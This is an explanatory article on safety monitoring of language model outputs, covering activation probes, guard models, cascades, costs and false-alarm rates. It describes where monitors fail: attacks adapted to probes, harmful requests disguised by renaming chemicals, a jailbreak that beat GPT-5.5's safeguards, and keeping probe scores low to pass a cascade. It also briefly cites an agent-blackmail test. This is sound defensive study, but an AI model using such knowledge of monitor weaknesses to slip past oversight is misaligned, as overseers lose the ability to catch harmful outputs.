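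These figures count arithmetic, but the difference in delay is much smaller. Llorente-Saguer found that a probe adds about 4 milliseconds if the monitored model is already running, while three guard models took 50 to 90 milliseconds. The guards therefore took about 12 to 22 times as long, rather than 21,000 times. Most of the probe's 4 milliseconds probably goes to copying hidden states and starting small operations. The comparison is rough because it used prompts rather than outputs, the monitored models were small, and the probe ran on a different graphics card from the guards.

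Waiting even 4 milliseconds after every token would slow a stream from 80 tokens a second to about 61. PGuard's small slowdown suggests that careful engineering can avoid most of this delay. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (Shu, Li and Xue, 2026) reports checks that take less than a millisecond per token, using a probe on a single middle layer. The probe reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions, but this measures its agreement with the guard, not its accuracy.

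### Training a probe to score unfinished responses

Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. The obvious approach is to give every token the label of its exchange. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is then −ln(p) for a token from a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a token from a harmless one, where p is the probe's score.

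This goes wrong when two exchanges start with the same harmless words and only one becomes harmful. The hidden states for the shared words are identical, so the probe has to give them the same score in both exchanges. The combined loss is

−ln(p) − ln(1 − p)

which is 2.41 if p is 0.1 but only 1.39, its lowest possible value, if p is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the score of a harmless opening towards 0.5. That would be a correct forecast for these two exchanges, but a monitor that detects harm should give the opening a low score until something harmful appears.

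Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways. First, they average the log-odds over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. If one token has log-odds of 8 and the 15 before it have −4, the average is −3.25, which gives a score of 0.04. The odd token alone would have scored over 0.999.

Second, they give more weight to positions where the probe is most confident of harm. If z̄ₜ is the averaged log-odds at position t, its weight is

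weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all positions)

If the averaged log-odds are −4 at 99 positions in an exchange and 3 at one, that one position gets 92% of the weight. The table shows how this weighting changes the loss, depending on whether the exchange was really harmful.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.98 | 0.38 |
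| Harmless | 0.05 | 2.80 |

Equal weights penalize the probe heavily for giving low scores to the harmless parts of a harmful exchange, and barely at all for a confident false alarm. Anthropic's weights do the reverse, which suits a monitor that stops a response at the first flag, because a single false alarm would cut off a harmless answer.

In deployment, the probe uses a running average like PGuard's instead of the 16-token window, so the server needs to store only one number per response rather than the latest 16 scores.

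### Results at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues trained such a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Using fewer layers made the result worse. Removing either the averaging or the weighting also made it worse, and removing both made it worst. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best.

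The researchers compared the probe with two guard models trained for the same task. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller guard model and almost as many as the larger one, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is fairer than most because all three monitors were trained on similar data and had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

However, the attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point, even after most of the harmful answer had appeared. And the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guards did. Their equal refusal rates on WildChat don't show this difference, presumably because few ordinary conversations are about advanced chemistry or biology. A service for laboratory researchers would have to set the threshold using those researchers'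 conversations.

### Accuracy, timeliness and cost in one test

Guan and colleagues compared four probes with two text monitors on responses from Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. One probe averages the hidden states over the text, and another uses only the last token's hidden state. The rolling probe averages over short windows and takes the highest result, while the attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. One text monitor is a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on the same data as the probes. The other is the 4-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which they used without further training.

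The table shows the position of the first flag as a share of the response's length, and only for harmful responses that the monitor caught.

| Monitor | AUROC, finished responses | Recall while streaming | Median position of first flag | Harmless responses flagged while streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
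| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Trained 7B text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3% | 5.8% |

Both text monitors are more accurate than any probe on finished responses. But on unfinished responses, the trained 7B monitor has the worst recall and the most false alarms, like the whole-response monitors that Li and colleagues ran on prefixes. Among the probes, the rolling version has a slightly lower AUROC than the averaging one but is much better for streaming. So a developer who chose a streaming monitor by its AUROC on finished responses could easily choose the wrong one.

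Qwen3Guard catches more harmful responses than the rolling probe and flags them earlier, but it raises more than three times as many false alarms. The table doesn't show which would have higher recall at the same false-positive rate. Qwen3Guard needs about 760,000 times as many extra operations as the rolling probe.

Neither is accurate enough to block responses by itself at these thresholds. If 1,000 of 10 million responses are harmful, the rolling probe would catch 913 of them and raise about 170,000 false alarms.

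The false-positive rates were also hard to control. Guan and colleagues set thresholds meant to give a 1% false-positive rate on finished responses. On the test responses, the actual rate was 3.9% for the averaging probe, 6.8% for the rolling probe and 2.1% for Qwen3Guard. The probes' recall of 90% and 93% at these thresholds therefore came with false-positive rates above the intended 1%.

### Probes for long texts

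Averaging the tokens' log-odds over a whole text can hide a short harmful passage. If the log-odds are 4 for each of 50 harmful tokens and −3 for each of the other 9,950, the average is −2.97, close to the −3 that an entirely harmless text would get.

One remedy is to give tokens different weights. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests several ways of doing this on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. The probes look for conversations that could lead to significant harm, which is a broader label than "unsafe". A softmax probe weights each token by the exponential of its own score, so that high scores count for more. An attention probe learns two sets of weights, one to score each token and another to decide how much that score should count:

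probe output = sum of (aⱼ × sⱼ) / sum of aⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ is its importance, which is always positive. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations and tested them on real ones. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the task, and used about a millionth of the computation.

Weighting tokens doesn't fully solve the problem of length. If each harmful token in the example counts 20 times as much as a harmless one, the average is 3.1 in a text with 150 harmless tokens but −2.4 in the text with 9,950, so the probe would flag the short text and miss the long one.

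Kramár and colleagues met the problem of long texts when they built probes for Google's Gemini, which screen prompts for cyberattack requests. Probes that they trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the attention probe raised too many false alarms on them. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers changed the probe instead. Their MultiMax probe first passes each hidden state through a small neural network, then applies several sets of weights, called heads. Each head keeps only its highest score from any token, and the probe adds up these scores:

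probe output = (highest score from head 1) + (highest score from head 2) + …

A harmful passage now has the same effect however much harmless text surrounds it, but every extra token increases the risk that the heads will produce a high score by mistake. Another version reduces this risk by taking weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and using the highest.

A streaming monitor needs little memory to use MultiMax, because it only has to store each head's highest score so far. Zhang and colleagues trained a ten-head version with about 412,000 learned weights, which needs roughly 824,000 operations per token. That is about twice what Anthropic estimates for its linear probe, but only about a ten-thousandth of what a 4-billion-parameter guard model needs.

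The best Gemini probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did with a detection prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and did better than the smaller Flash Lite. Google has since used what it learned to add probes to the public versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues found that they had to vary the training prompts as well as change the probe. Their methods did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor.

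### Polynomial probes

A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, so it can't recognise that two things are dangerous only in combination. For instance, a chemical's name and a question about ventilation may each be innocent. Oldfield and colleagues address this by adding products of the numbers in the hidden state. With two numbers, h₁ and h₂, a second-order probe computes

z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + c₁h₁² + c₂h₂² + c₃h₁h₂

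The last term can be large only when both numbers are large. A hidden state with 4,000 numbers has about 8 million pairs of numbers. To avoid learning a separate weight for each pair, the researchers compute 64 weighted sums of the hidden state, square each one and add the squares using learned weights. Higher-order terms use the third, fourth and fifth powers of other weighted sums.

The researchers train the linear part first, then freeze it and add one order at a time. The probe can therefore stop after any order and still return a usable score. It stops after the linear part if the score is close to 0 or 1, and calculates the higher orders only for unclear cases. This was about as accurate as the full fifth-order probe and took only slightly more computation than a linear one.

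The gain in accuracy is small, though. On harmful prompts from the WildGuardMix collection, the F1 scores were:

| Monitored model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe improves on the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. Scores varied much more with the data. The linear probe for Gemma had an F1 of 97.83 on examples held back from the training set, almost ten points higher than on the test set. A developer would probably gain more from better training examples than from a more complicated probe.

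### Reusing the layer that drafts tokens

Some recent models come with an extra layer that predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks several predictions in a single pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one by one. Zhang and colleagues turn this layer into a monitor with a method they call Speculative Probing.

The layer normally takes the model's latest hidden state and the newest token as input. Speculative Probing replaces the token with a learned list of numbers. The layer combines this list with the results the server has already saved for the rest of the text. The monitor then takes a weighted sum of the layer's output and applies a sigmoid. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, training changes only about 8,200 numbers. The monitor can also run the layer several times in a row, with a different learned list each time.

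In one test, the researchers hid personal data in half of a set of long documents. A small neural network that received a single averaged hidden state labelled 72% of the documents correctly. MultiMax and Speculative Probing both labelled all 100 test documents correctly, which shows how much accuracy averaging can lose when the evidence is short.

The next table shows accuracy on prompts for the same Qwen model. The researchers trained the probes on 10,000 examples from the Nemotron safety collection, then tested them on more prompts from that collection and, without retraining, on prompts from WildGuardMix.

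| Monitor | Nemotron | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network on one hidden state | 74.1% | 69.0% |
| MultiMax | 80.5% | 69.0% |
| Speculative Probing, two runs of the layer | 78.2% | 79.0% |

Two 8-billion-parameter guard models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, scored 74.5% and 67.3% on the Nemotron prompts. Neither was trained on Nemotron examples, so the comparison favours the probes. The WildGuardMix column better indicates how a probe would perform on unfamiliar traffic. MultiMax no longer leads there, although this is a single test on one model.

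Zhang and colleagues describe their method as cheaper than MultiMax, but this depends on how often the monitor checks. They give the costs as formulas, not as measured times. Let n be the number of tokens so far, d the size of the hidden state and m the width of MultiMax's small network. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are

MultiMax: n × d × m for the whole text

Speculative Probing: d² + n × d for each check

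For a text of 2,048 tokens, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a width of 100, MultiMax needs about 839 million operations. One check with Speculative Probing needs about 25 million, so it needs far less compute for a single check at the end. In a stream, however, MultiMax needs only 0.4 million operations for each new token, because it keeps its highest scores so far. At this length, Speculative Probing needs less compute only if it checks less often than about once every 61 tokens.

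The method also needs thousands of labelled examples for each task and a model with a suitable drafting layer. It worked less well on MiniCPM4.1, whose developers added the layer after training the main model. For example, with this model it was 66.5% accurate at recognising whether a model had considered several hypotheses in its working notes, compared with 78.5% for MultiMax.

### Invented names and coming actions

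Probes can also extract items from a response. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. To label individual tokens for training, they used a language model with web search to check the items in a set of responses. The trained probes run without the search.

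On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. A made-up citation can look just like a real one, so it may be hard for a text monitor to recognise without looking it up. The hidden states may help because they can reflect how certain the model is. But AUROC doesn't measure how many fabrications the probe would catch at a low false-positive rate.

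A probe may detect an action before the model has written it. In Sarfati's *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, a study from the AI research company Goodfire, a linear probe predicts whether an AI agent's next computer command will change a file that existed before the agent started work. The probe detected the change in most cases where the agent had written no reasoning, and it did better than an LLM judge that read the agent's reasoning.

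This early warning adds little when blocking a single command, because a service can hold the command until it is complete and check it then, as DefenseClaw does. The probe would be more useful when the written command doesn't reveal its effect, for example when the command runs a program that changes files.

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, questions whether probes predict actions. It reports negative results for three methods on three families of models, including in a test where a model could blackmail somebody. A probe may only detect that the prompt describes a situation in which bad behaviour is likely. It would then perform well across a mixture of safe and dangerous situations, but couldn't predict which runs of the same situation would end badly. Developers can test for this by running an agent many times on one task and checking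 whether the probe gives higher scores to the runs in which the agent misbehaves.

### Access to the hidden states

Using a probe requires access to the model's hidden states. *Rogue AI agents* points out that a company using a closed model therefore has to trust the provider with this part of the monitoring. The alternative it gives is a model with open weights, such as GPT-OSS 20B, on which the post's probe for risky tool use was right 90.3% of the time.

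A customer can also copy a closed model's answers into an open model and apply a probe there. Guan and colleagues similarly passed a 14-billion-parameter model's answers through Qwen2.5-32B, for which they already had a probe. Later training on harmless data had undone much of the smaller model's safety training. Blocking the flagged answers cut the success rate of attacks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe therefore worked on another model's text, but running the 32-billion-parameter model takes more computation than running a small guard.

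### Retraining and surface cues

Unlike a guard model, which can read text from any source, a probe is fitted to the hidden states of one model. Llorente-Saguer tested whether probes trained on base models still work after instruction tuning. In three of four model families, AUROC fell by at most 0.010. In the fourth, Gemma 3, the reused probe had an AUROC of 0.922 and a recall of 17.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.979 and 75.1% for a new probe trained on the instruction-tuned model.

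An operator should therefore retest the probe after every model update, measuring recall at a low false-positive rate, or they may not notice that it needs retraining. Retraining is a smaller problem because it takes little computation, and Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that a few hundred labelled prompts can be enough for a simple task.

A probe can also learn an irrelevant feature that happens to separate the training examples. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful prompt used for training ended with a full stop or similar mark, but only 0.1% of the ordinary harmless ones did. A rule based only on the final punctuation would have had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training, but a less careful developer could have published an excellent result for a probe that only detected punctuation.

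Guard models can learn such cues too. The risk is probably greater for probes because developers often train them on small datasets, and a list of several thousand weights is hard to inspect. Polynomial probes aren't much easier to inspect. Oldfield and colleagues can calculate exactly how much each pair of numbers contributed to a verdict, but for a request about building a nuclear bomb, the largest contributions they list are 0.005 out of a total of 18.11. The best protection is to test a probe on harmful and harmless examples from sources not used to train it.

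### False alarms in service

Low computing costs don't help much if people have to review too many false alarms. Suppose 100 of an AI agent's 10,000 sessions are bad. Running a probe costs $50, compared with $250 for an LLM judge. The probe catches 95 of the bad sessions, but it also flags 9% of the good ones, which is 891 sessions.

If reviewers cost $30 an hour and spend a minute on each flagged session, the $200 saved by using the probe would pay for 400 reviews. The probe flags 986 sessions, which would cost about $490 to review. If the judge caught as many bad sessions but flagged fewer than about 590 sessions in total, its lower review costs would outweigh its higher price.

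## Sending only suspicious outputs to a slower monitor

A service can combine a cheap probe with an expensive judge. With the 10,000 agent sessions in the last example, it could run the probe on every session for $50 and the judge only on the 986 sessions that the probe flags. Judging all 10,000 sessions would cost $250, so judging only the flagged ones would add about $25. In a cascade like this, passing an output to the slower monitor is called escalation.

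The average cost per output is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of running the cheap monitor on one output, c₂ is the cost of running the slow one, and e is the share of outputs that the cascade escalates. Here that gives 0.5 cents + 0.0986 × 2.5 cents, or about 0.75 cents per session. Running the judge on everything would cost 2.5 cents.

### What a cascade can catch

If the service acts only on outputs that both monitors flag, then

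overall recall = r₁ × r₂

overall false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

where r₁ and f₁ are the cheap monitor's recall and false-positive rate, and r₂ and f₂ are the slow monitor's rates on the outputs that reach it. Since r₂ can't be more than 1, overall recall can't exceed the cheap monitor's recall. The probe caught 95 of the 100 bad sessions, so even a perfect judge would leave five undetected.

False alarms are much easier to correct than misses. Suppose the judge flags 90 of the 95 bad sessions and 5% of the 891 good ones. Reviewers receive 135 sessions instead of 986, and at 50 cents each, the reviews cost about $68 instead of $493. A false alarm from the cheap monitor usually leads to only one extra run of the slow monitor, so the operator can lower the cheap monitor's threshold until it misses very little.

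The operator has to measure r₂ and f₂ on escalated outputs. The harmless outputs among these are the ones that most resemble harmful outputs, so a guard that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic may wrongly flag a much larger share of the harmless outputs a probe sends it.

When bad outputs are rare, nearly all the outputs the cascade escalates are harmless, so e is almost equal to f₁. *StepShield* (2026) illustrates this with a monitor for AI agents. Pattern rules, whose cost the paper counts as zero, settle 74.2% of an agent's steps, and an LLM judge checks the other 25.8% at $0.0003 per step. A million steps therefore cost about $77 instead of $300. The saving stayed at 74–75% when the researchers varied how often agents misbehaved, because the number of harmless steps that the rules can't settle determines most of the cost.

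### Anthropic's two cascades

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built two cascades to replace their exchange classifier, the monitor that reads the prompt and response together. In the earlier cascade, a small guard model reads every exchange and escalates about 10% to a larger guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small guard costs about a third as much to run. If the larger guard's cost is 1, the cascade costs

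1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The small guard accounts for 0.333 of this, or 77%, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore save at most the remaining 23%. To save more, the researchers needed a monitor that used less compute for most of the traffic.

Their production system uses an activation probe for this, which takes almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055. That is about one eighth of 0.433, which matches the reported saving.

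The next table compares both cascades with Anthropic's older systems. As before, a method counts as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions about weapons.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per million attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for prompt and response | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
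| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

All these figures are Anthropic's own. The refusal rate for the production system comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the monitor ran on real traffic but the service didn't act on its results. The probe escalated about 110 exchanges for each one that the full system would have refused, so the probe alone would have been unusable for blocking at that threshold.

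The 0.05% refusal rate is 32% lower than the 0.073% in the table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as an 87% drop because it uses the 0.38% rate from an earlier study for comparison. The production system refuses more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade, so its main advantage over them is that it needs less computation. According to Anthropic, it uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

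Escalating less traffic accounts for only part of the savings. The earlier cascade cuts cost by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but the formula accounts for only a factor of 1/0.433, or 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated larger guard alone cut the cost by a factor of three, partly because the company improved how it runs its models. Multiplying those two factors gives 6.9, more than the reported 5.4, so at least one of the figures must be approximate. For the production system, the formula accounts for a factor of about 18 out of 43. A developer who adds a cascade to an existing guard should expect a saving closer to 18 than to 43, and only if a probe can keep escalation as low as 5.5%.

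The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, testers found one serious failure in the production system. If that system were only as strong as the earlier cascade, a test of that size would still produce one failure or none about half the time. The two cascades also protected different Claude models. Experts working outside the bounty programme found methods that beat the earlier cascade on every question, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

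### Combining the two scores

In the production system, the guard doesn't simply overrule the probe. For an escalated exchange, the system adds the log-odds from both:

final = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × guard

Suppose the service refuses an exchange when the final value is above zero, and the guard gives a score of −4. If the probe gives 1, the final value is −1.25 and the answer goes through. If the probe gives 6, the final value is 1.5 and the service refuses. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a guard score that indicates the exchange is harmless.

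Combining scores helps if the two monitors make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor's score is off by a random error of the same typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. The error of the plain average has a typical size of

√((1 + ρ)/2)

times the original. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the error by only 2.5%. With a correlation of 0.4, it reduces the error by 16%, and with no correlation by 29%.

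Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger guard's than the two guards' scores did with each other. The two guard models process the same text in much the same way, whereas the probe uses Claude's hidden states. Combining the probe with the larger guard stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two guards helped only a little. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well.

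The correlation is only indirect evidence about errors. Two accurate monitors will agree on many exchanges because both are right, so a low correlation could also mean that one is less accurate. Combining the monitors gave a better result, which is stronger evidence that the probe adds something.

The researchers also tested a cascade of this kind on their collection of attacks, and it stopped more of them than the larger guard did alone, using a hundredth of the computation. Since the guard accounts for nearly all the computation, the cascade must have escalated only about 1% of traffic in that test. Anthropic chose to use more computation in production, escalating 5.5% of traffic.

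### When both monitors make the same mistake

Averaging the two monitors' scores can't catch an attack that both would score low. The guard never runs on such an attack, because the probe's low score keeps the exchange from reaching it.

*PGuard* contains a small test in which mistakes did coincide. The Alibaba team used PGuard to screen every exchange and YuFeng-XGuard, a guard that can reason in writing, to review the ones it flagged. The test consisted of attempts to get a model to break its rules. These are the results for responses:

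| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard alone | 95.0% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 90.5% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| PGuard, then YuFeng-XGuard | 100% | 86.4% | 92.7% |

The pair has the same recall as each monitor alone, which can happen only if both missed the same responses. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have caught about 75% (0.864 × 0.864). The monitors had no false alarms in common, so the pair raised none, and *PGuard* points out that the whole gain comes from precision. When the slow monitor has to confirm every flag, shared misses don't lower recall any further, but shared false alarms remain.

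These percentages could come from a test with as few as 22 harmful responses, of which both monitors missed three. So few responses would be too few to show how often the two monitors make the same mistake.

On responses to Alpaca's ordinary instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215%, and PGuard and the slower guard together blocked 0.056%, or 16 responses. The paper calculates that the cascade avoids 99.8% of calls to the slower guard. But Alpaca is unusually easy, and on responses from WildChat's real conversations, versions of PGuard built on a similar model flagged 4.7–5.4%. If the version in the cascade behaves the same way, a chat service would avoid about 95% of the calls, and its slower guard would need more than twenty times the capacity the Alpaca result suggests.

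### Escalating only the uncertain cases

A cascade can use two thresholds, so that it accepts the fast monitor's label when the score is very low or very high and sends only the outputs in between to the slow monitor. *StepShield* does this with its pattern rules, and Kramár and colleagues do it with probes for Gemini. A harmful output is then passed as safe without slow review only if it scores below the lower threshold. But a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold goes uncorrected, because the slow monitor never receives it.

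On prompts about cyberattacks, escalating about 8% of cases from the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the ranking could change in another test. Escalating more than the share that worked best made the results worse, so the slower monitor was not more accurate on every prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, escalating 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash. The 8% and the fiftieth may come from different settings, or the escalated prompts may have been shorter than average. A language model's cost rises with the length of the text, so e in the cost formula should be the share of the slow monitor's total workload that the cascade sends it. Using the share of outputs instead underestimates the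 cost if long texts are escalated more often than short ones.

### Learning which cases to send on

A fast monitor's uncertainty doesn't always show whether a slower monitor would do better. Both may do badly on the same case, or the fast monitor may be confident but wrong. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a separate classifier, called a router, to recognise cases that a small guard model gets wrong and a large one gets right. In one example, the small model labels a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman* as harmful, while the large one labels it as safe.

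The small and large guards were the versions of Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters. On WildGuardMix, their F1 scores were 0.67 and 0.71, respectively. A perfect router would have reached 0.81 while using the large guard on only 5.09% of cases. It would beat the large guard alone because it would keep the small guard's verdict wherever that was right. No real router can do this, since it would need the correct labels in advance.

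The real router is a small neural network that takes the small guard's last hidden state as input. Lee and colleagues used an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well it picked the right cases to escalate. It averaged 0.50 over six test collections, compared with 0.35 for a rule that escalates whenever the small guard is uncertain (when the guard's score is between about 0.11 and 0.89).

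Unlike a cascade that reviews only flagged outputs, a router can also send the larger guard an output that the small guard confidently labelled safe, so the system's recall can exceed the small guard's. However, training the router requires labelled examples on which the two guards disagree. These are scarce, so Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example. The router also depends on the particular pair of guards, and replacing either would probably mean retraining it.

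### Filtering by topic first

In OpenAI's cascade for cybersecurity, a fast classifier first checks only whether an exchange concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard classifies the cyber activity in the response and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI described this design for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In April, it extended the design for GPT-5.5 to block large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities by users outside its programme for verified security professionals.

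A topic is usually easier to recognise than harmful intent, so a topic filter can have high recall without much training on attacks. But it also escalates every harmless exchange on the subject, including students' homework and routine security fixes. If 2% of a chat service's traffic concerns security, the filter sends about 2% of traffic to the reasoning monitor. On a product for programmers, that share could be many times higher, and the cost of running the monitor would rise with it.

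An attacker can still try to hide the topic. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that made Claude refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A filter for chemistry might label such an exchange as cooking and never escalate it. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of an attack rather than a topic. This may help with disguised requests, but it is a harder task.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a method that got past them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The method took experts six hours to develop. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration error. OpenAI says the final configuration blocked all the serious attacks confirmed in its other external tests. The institute's test covered the model's own refusals as well as the monitors,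 so the result doesn't show whether the topic filter or the reasoning monitor failed.

### Checking a random sample instead

A service could spend the same money on slow checks of randomly chosen outputs. Suppose it produces 10 million outputs, of which 1,000 are bad, and can afford to check 550,000 (5.5%). A random sample of that size contains about 55 bad outputs on average, so the slow monitor can't find more than that on average, however good it is. If a probe with 90% recall chooses the 550,000 outputs instead, 900 of them are bad.

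But the slow monitor checks only what the probe sends it, so the cascade provides no information about the 100 bad outputs that the probe missed. The operator can learn about these by also having the slow monitor check a small random sample of the outputs that the probe did not flag. Checking 100,000 of them would raise the slow monitor's workload from 5.5% to 6.5% of traffic.

That audit would find about one of the 100 missed outputs, which is too few to estimate the probe's recall. It would be more useful if a new attack suddenly caused the probe to miss 5,000 bad outputs, because the audit would then contain about 53 of them. The operator can get more from a small audit by using weighted sampling like Pinterest's to choose more outputs from just below the probe's threshold.

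Random checks are also harder to evade. An attacker who has learned to keep the probe's score low can get past the cascade every time. If the slow monitor also checks a random 5.5% of outputs, it has a 94% chance of checking at least one of 50 such attempts. One detection may be enough to suspend the account, though it comes too late to stop the earlier answers. The slow monitor can also miss an attack that it checks, so people should label some of the randomly selected outputs themselves to find what both monitors miss.

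### Delay, surges and drift

In a cascade, some users wait much longer than the average delay suggests. If the slow monitor takes 500 milliseconds and the cascade escalates 5.5% of responses, the slow monitor adds an average of 28 milliseconds per response, but it delays one response in 18 by half a second and the rest not at all. These delays fall mostly on people whose work resembles the harm being monitored for, such as chemists and security engineers, who may have a large share of their conversations escalated. A monitor that writes out its reasoning could delay each escalated response by several seconds.

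When responses are streamed, the operator also has to decide what to do while the slower monitor runs. According to NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stops streaming when a classifier that reads its activations flags the output, and a separate check then determines whether to resume. This keeps the suspicious passage from the user but causes a visible pause. The pause may be longer in a long conversation, because a monitor that hasn't processed the earlier turns has to process the whole conversation before it can return a verdict.

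Surges are a more serious problem, since an operator usually buys only enough capacity for the normal escalation rate. One experimental probe tested by Kramár and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.12% of short harmless prompts but 82.14% of very long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If a tenth of the traffic switched from short prompts to very long ones, this probe would escalate 9.2% of harmless prompts, about eight times as many. The slow monitor's workload would grow even more, because the extra prompts it received would be the long ones. Testing on unusual traffic before launch can prevent much of the problem, since the probe they selected for further tests was much more stable and its false-positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%.

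An attacker could also cause a surge by sending many harmless requests that look suspicious. The service can have the slow monitor check the highest-scoring outputs first. For outputs that the slow monitor can't reach in time, the service can apply a stricter threshold to the fast monitor's score instead of failing open or closed. It would refuse more harmless requests until the surge passed, but it would still have some protection.

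The right threshold also changes as users, attacks and the monitored model change. If an operator keeps the threshold fixed, the cost of running the slower monitor will vary with the traffic. Always escalating the highest-scoring 5.5% of outputs keeps that cost steady, but during a wave of attacks some harmful outputs may fall outside that 5.5%.

The escalation rate is easy to track because it needs no labels. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate is only weak evidence that the cascade still works. If 1,000 of 10 million outputs are harmful, a probe that stopped detecting harm altogether would lower the escalation rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The operator therefore needs to run the same set of known harmful exchanges through the whole cascade after every update, adding new attacks as they appear.
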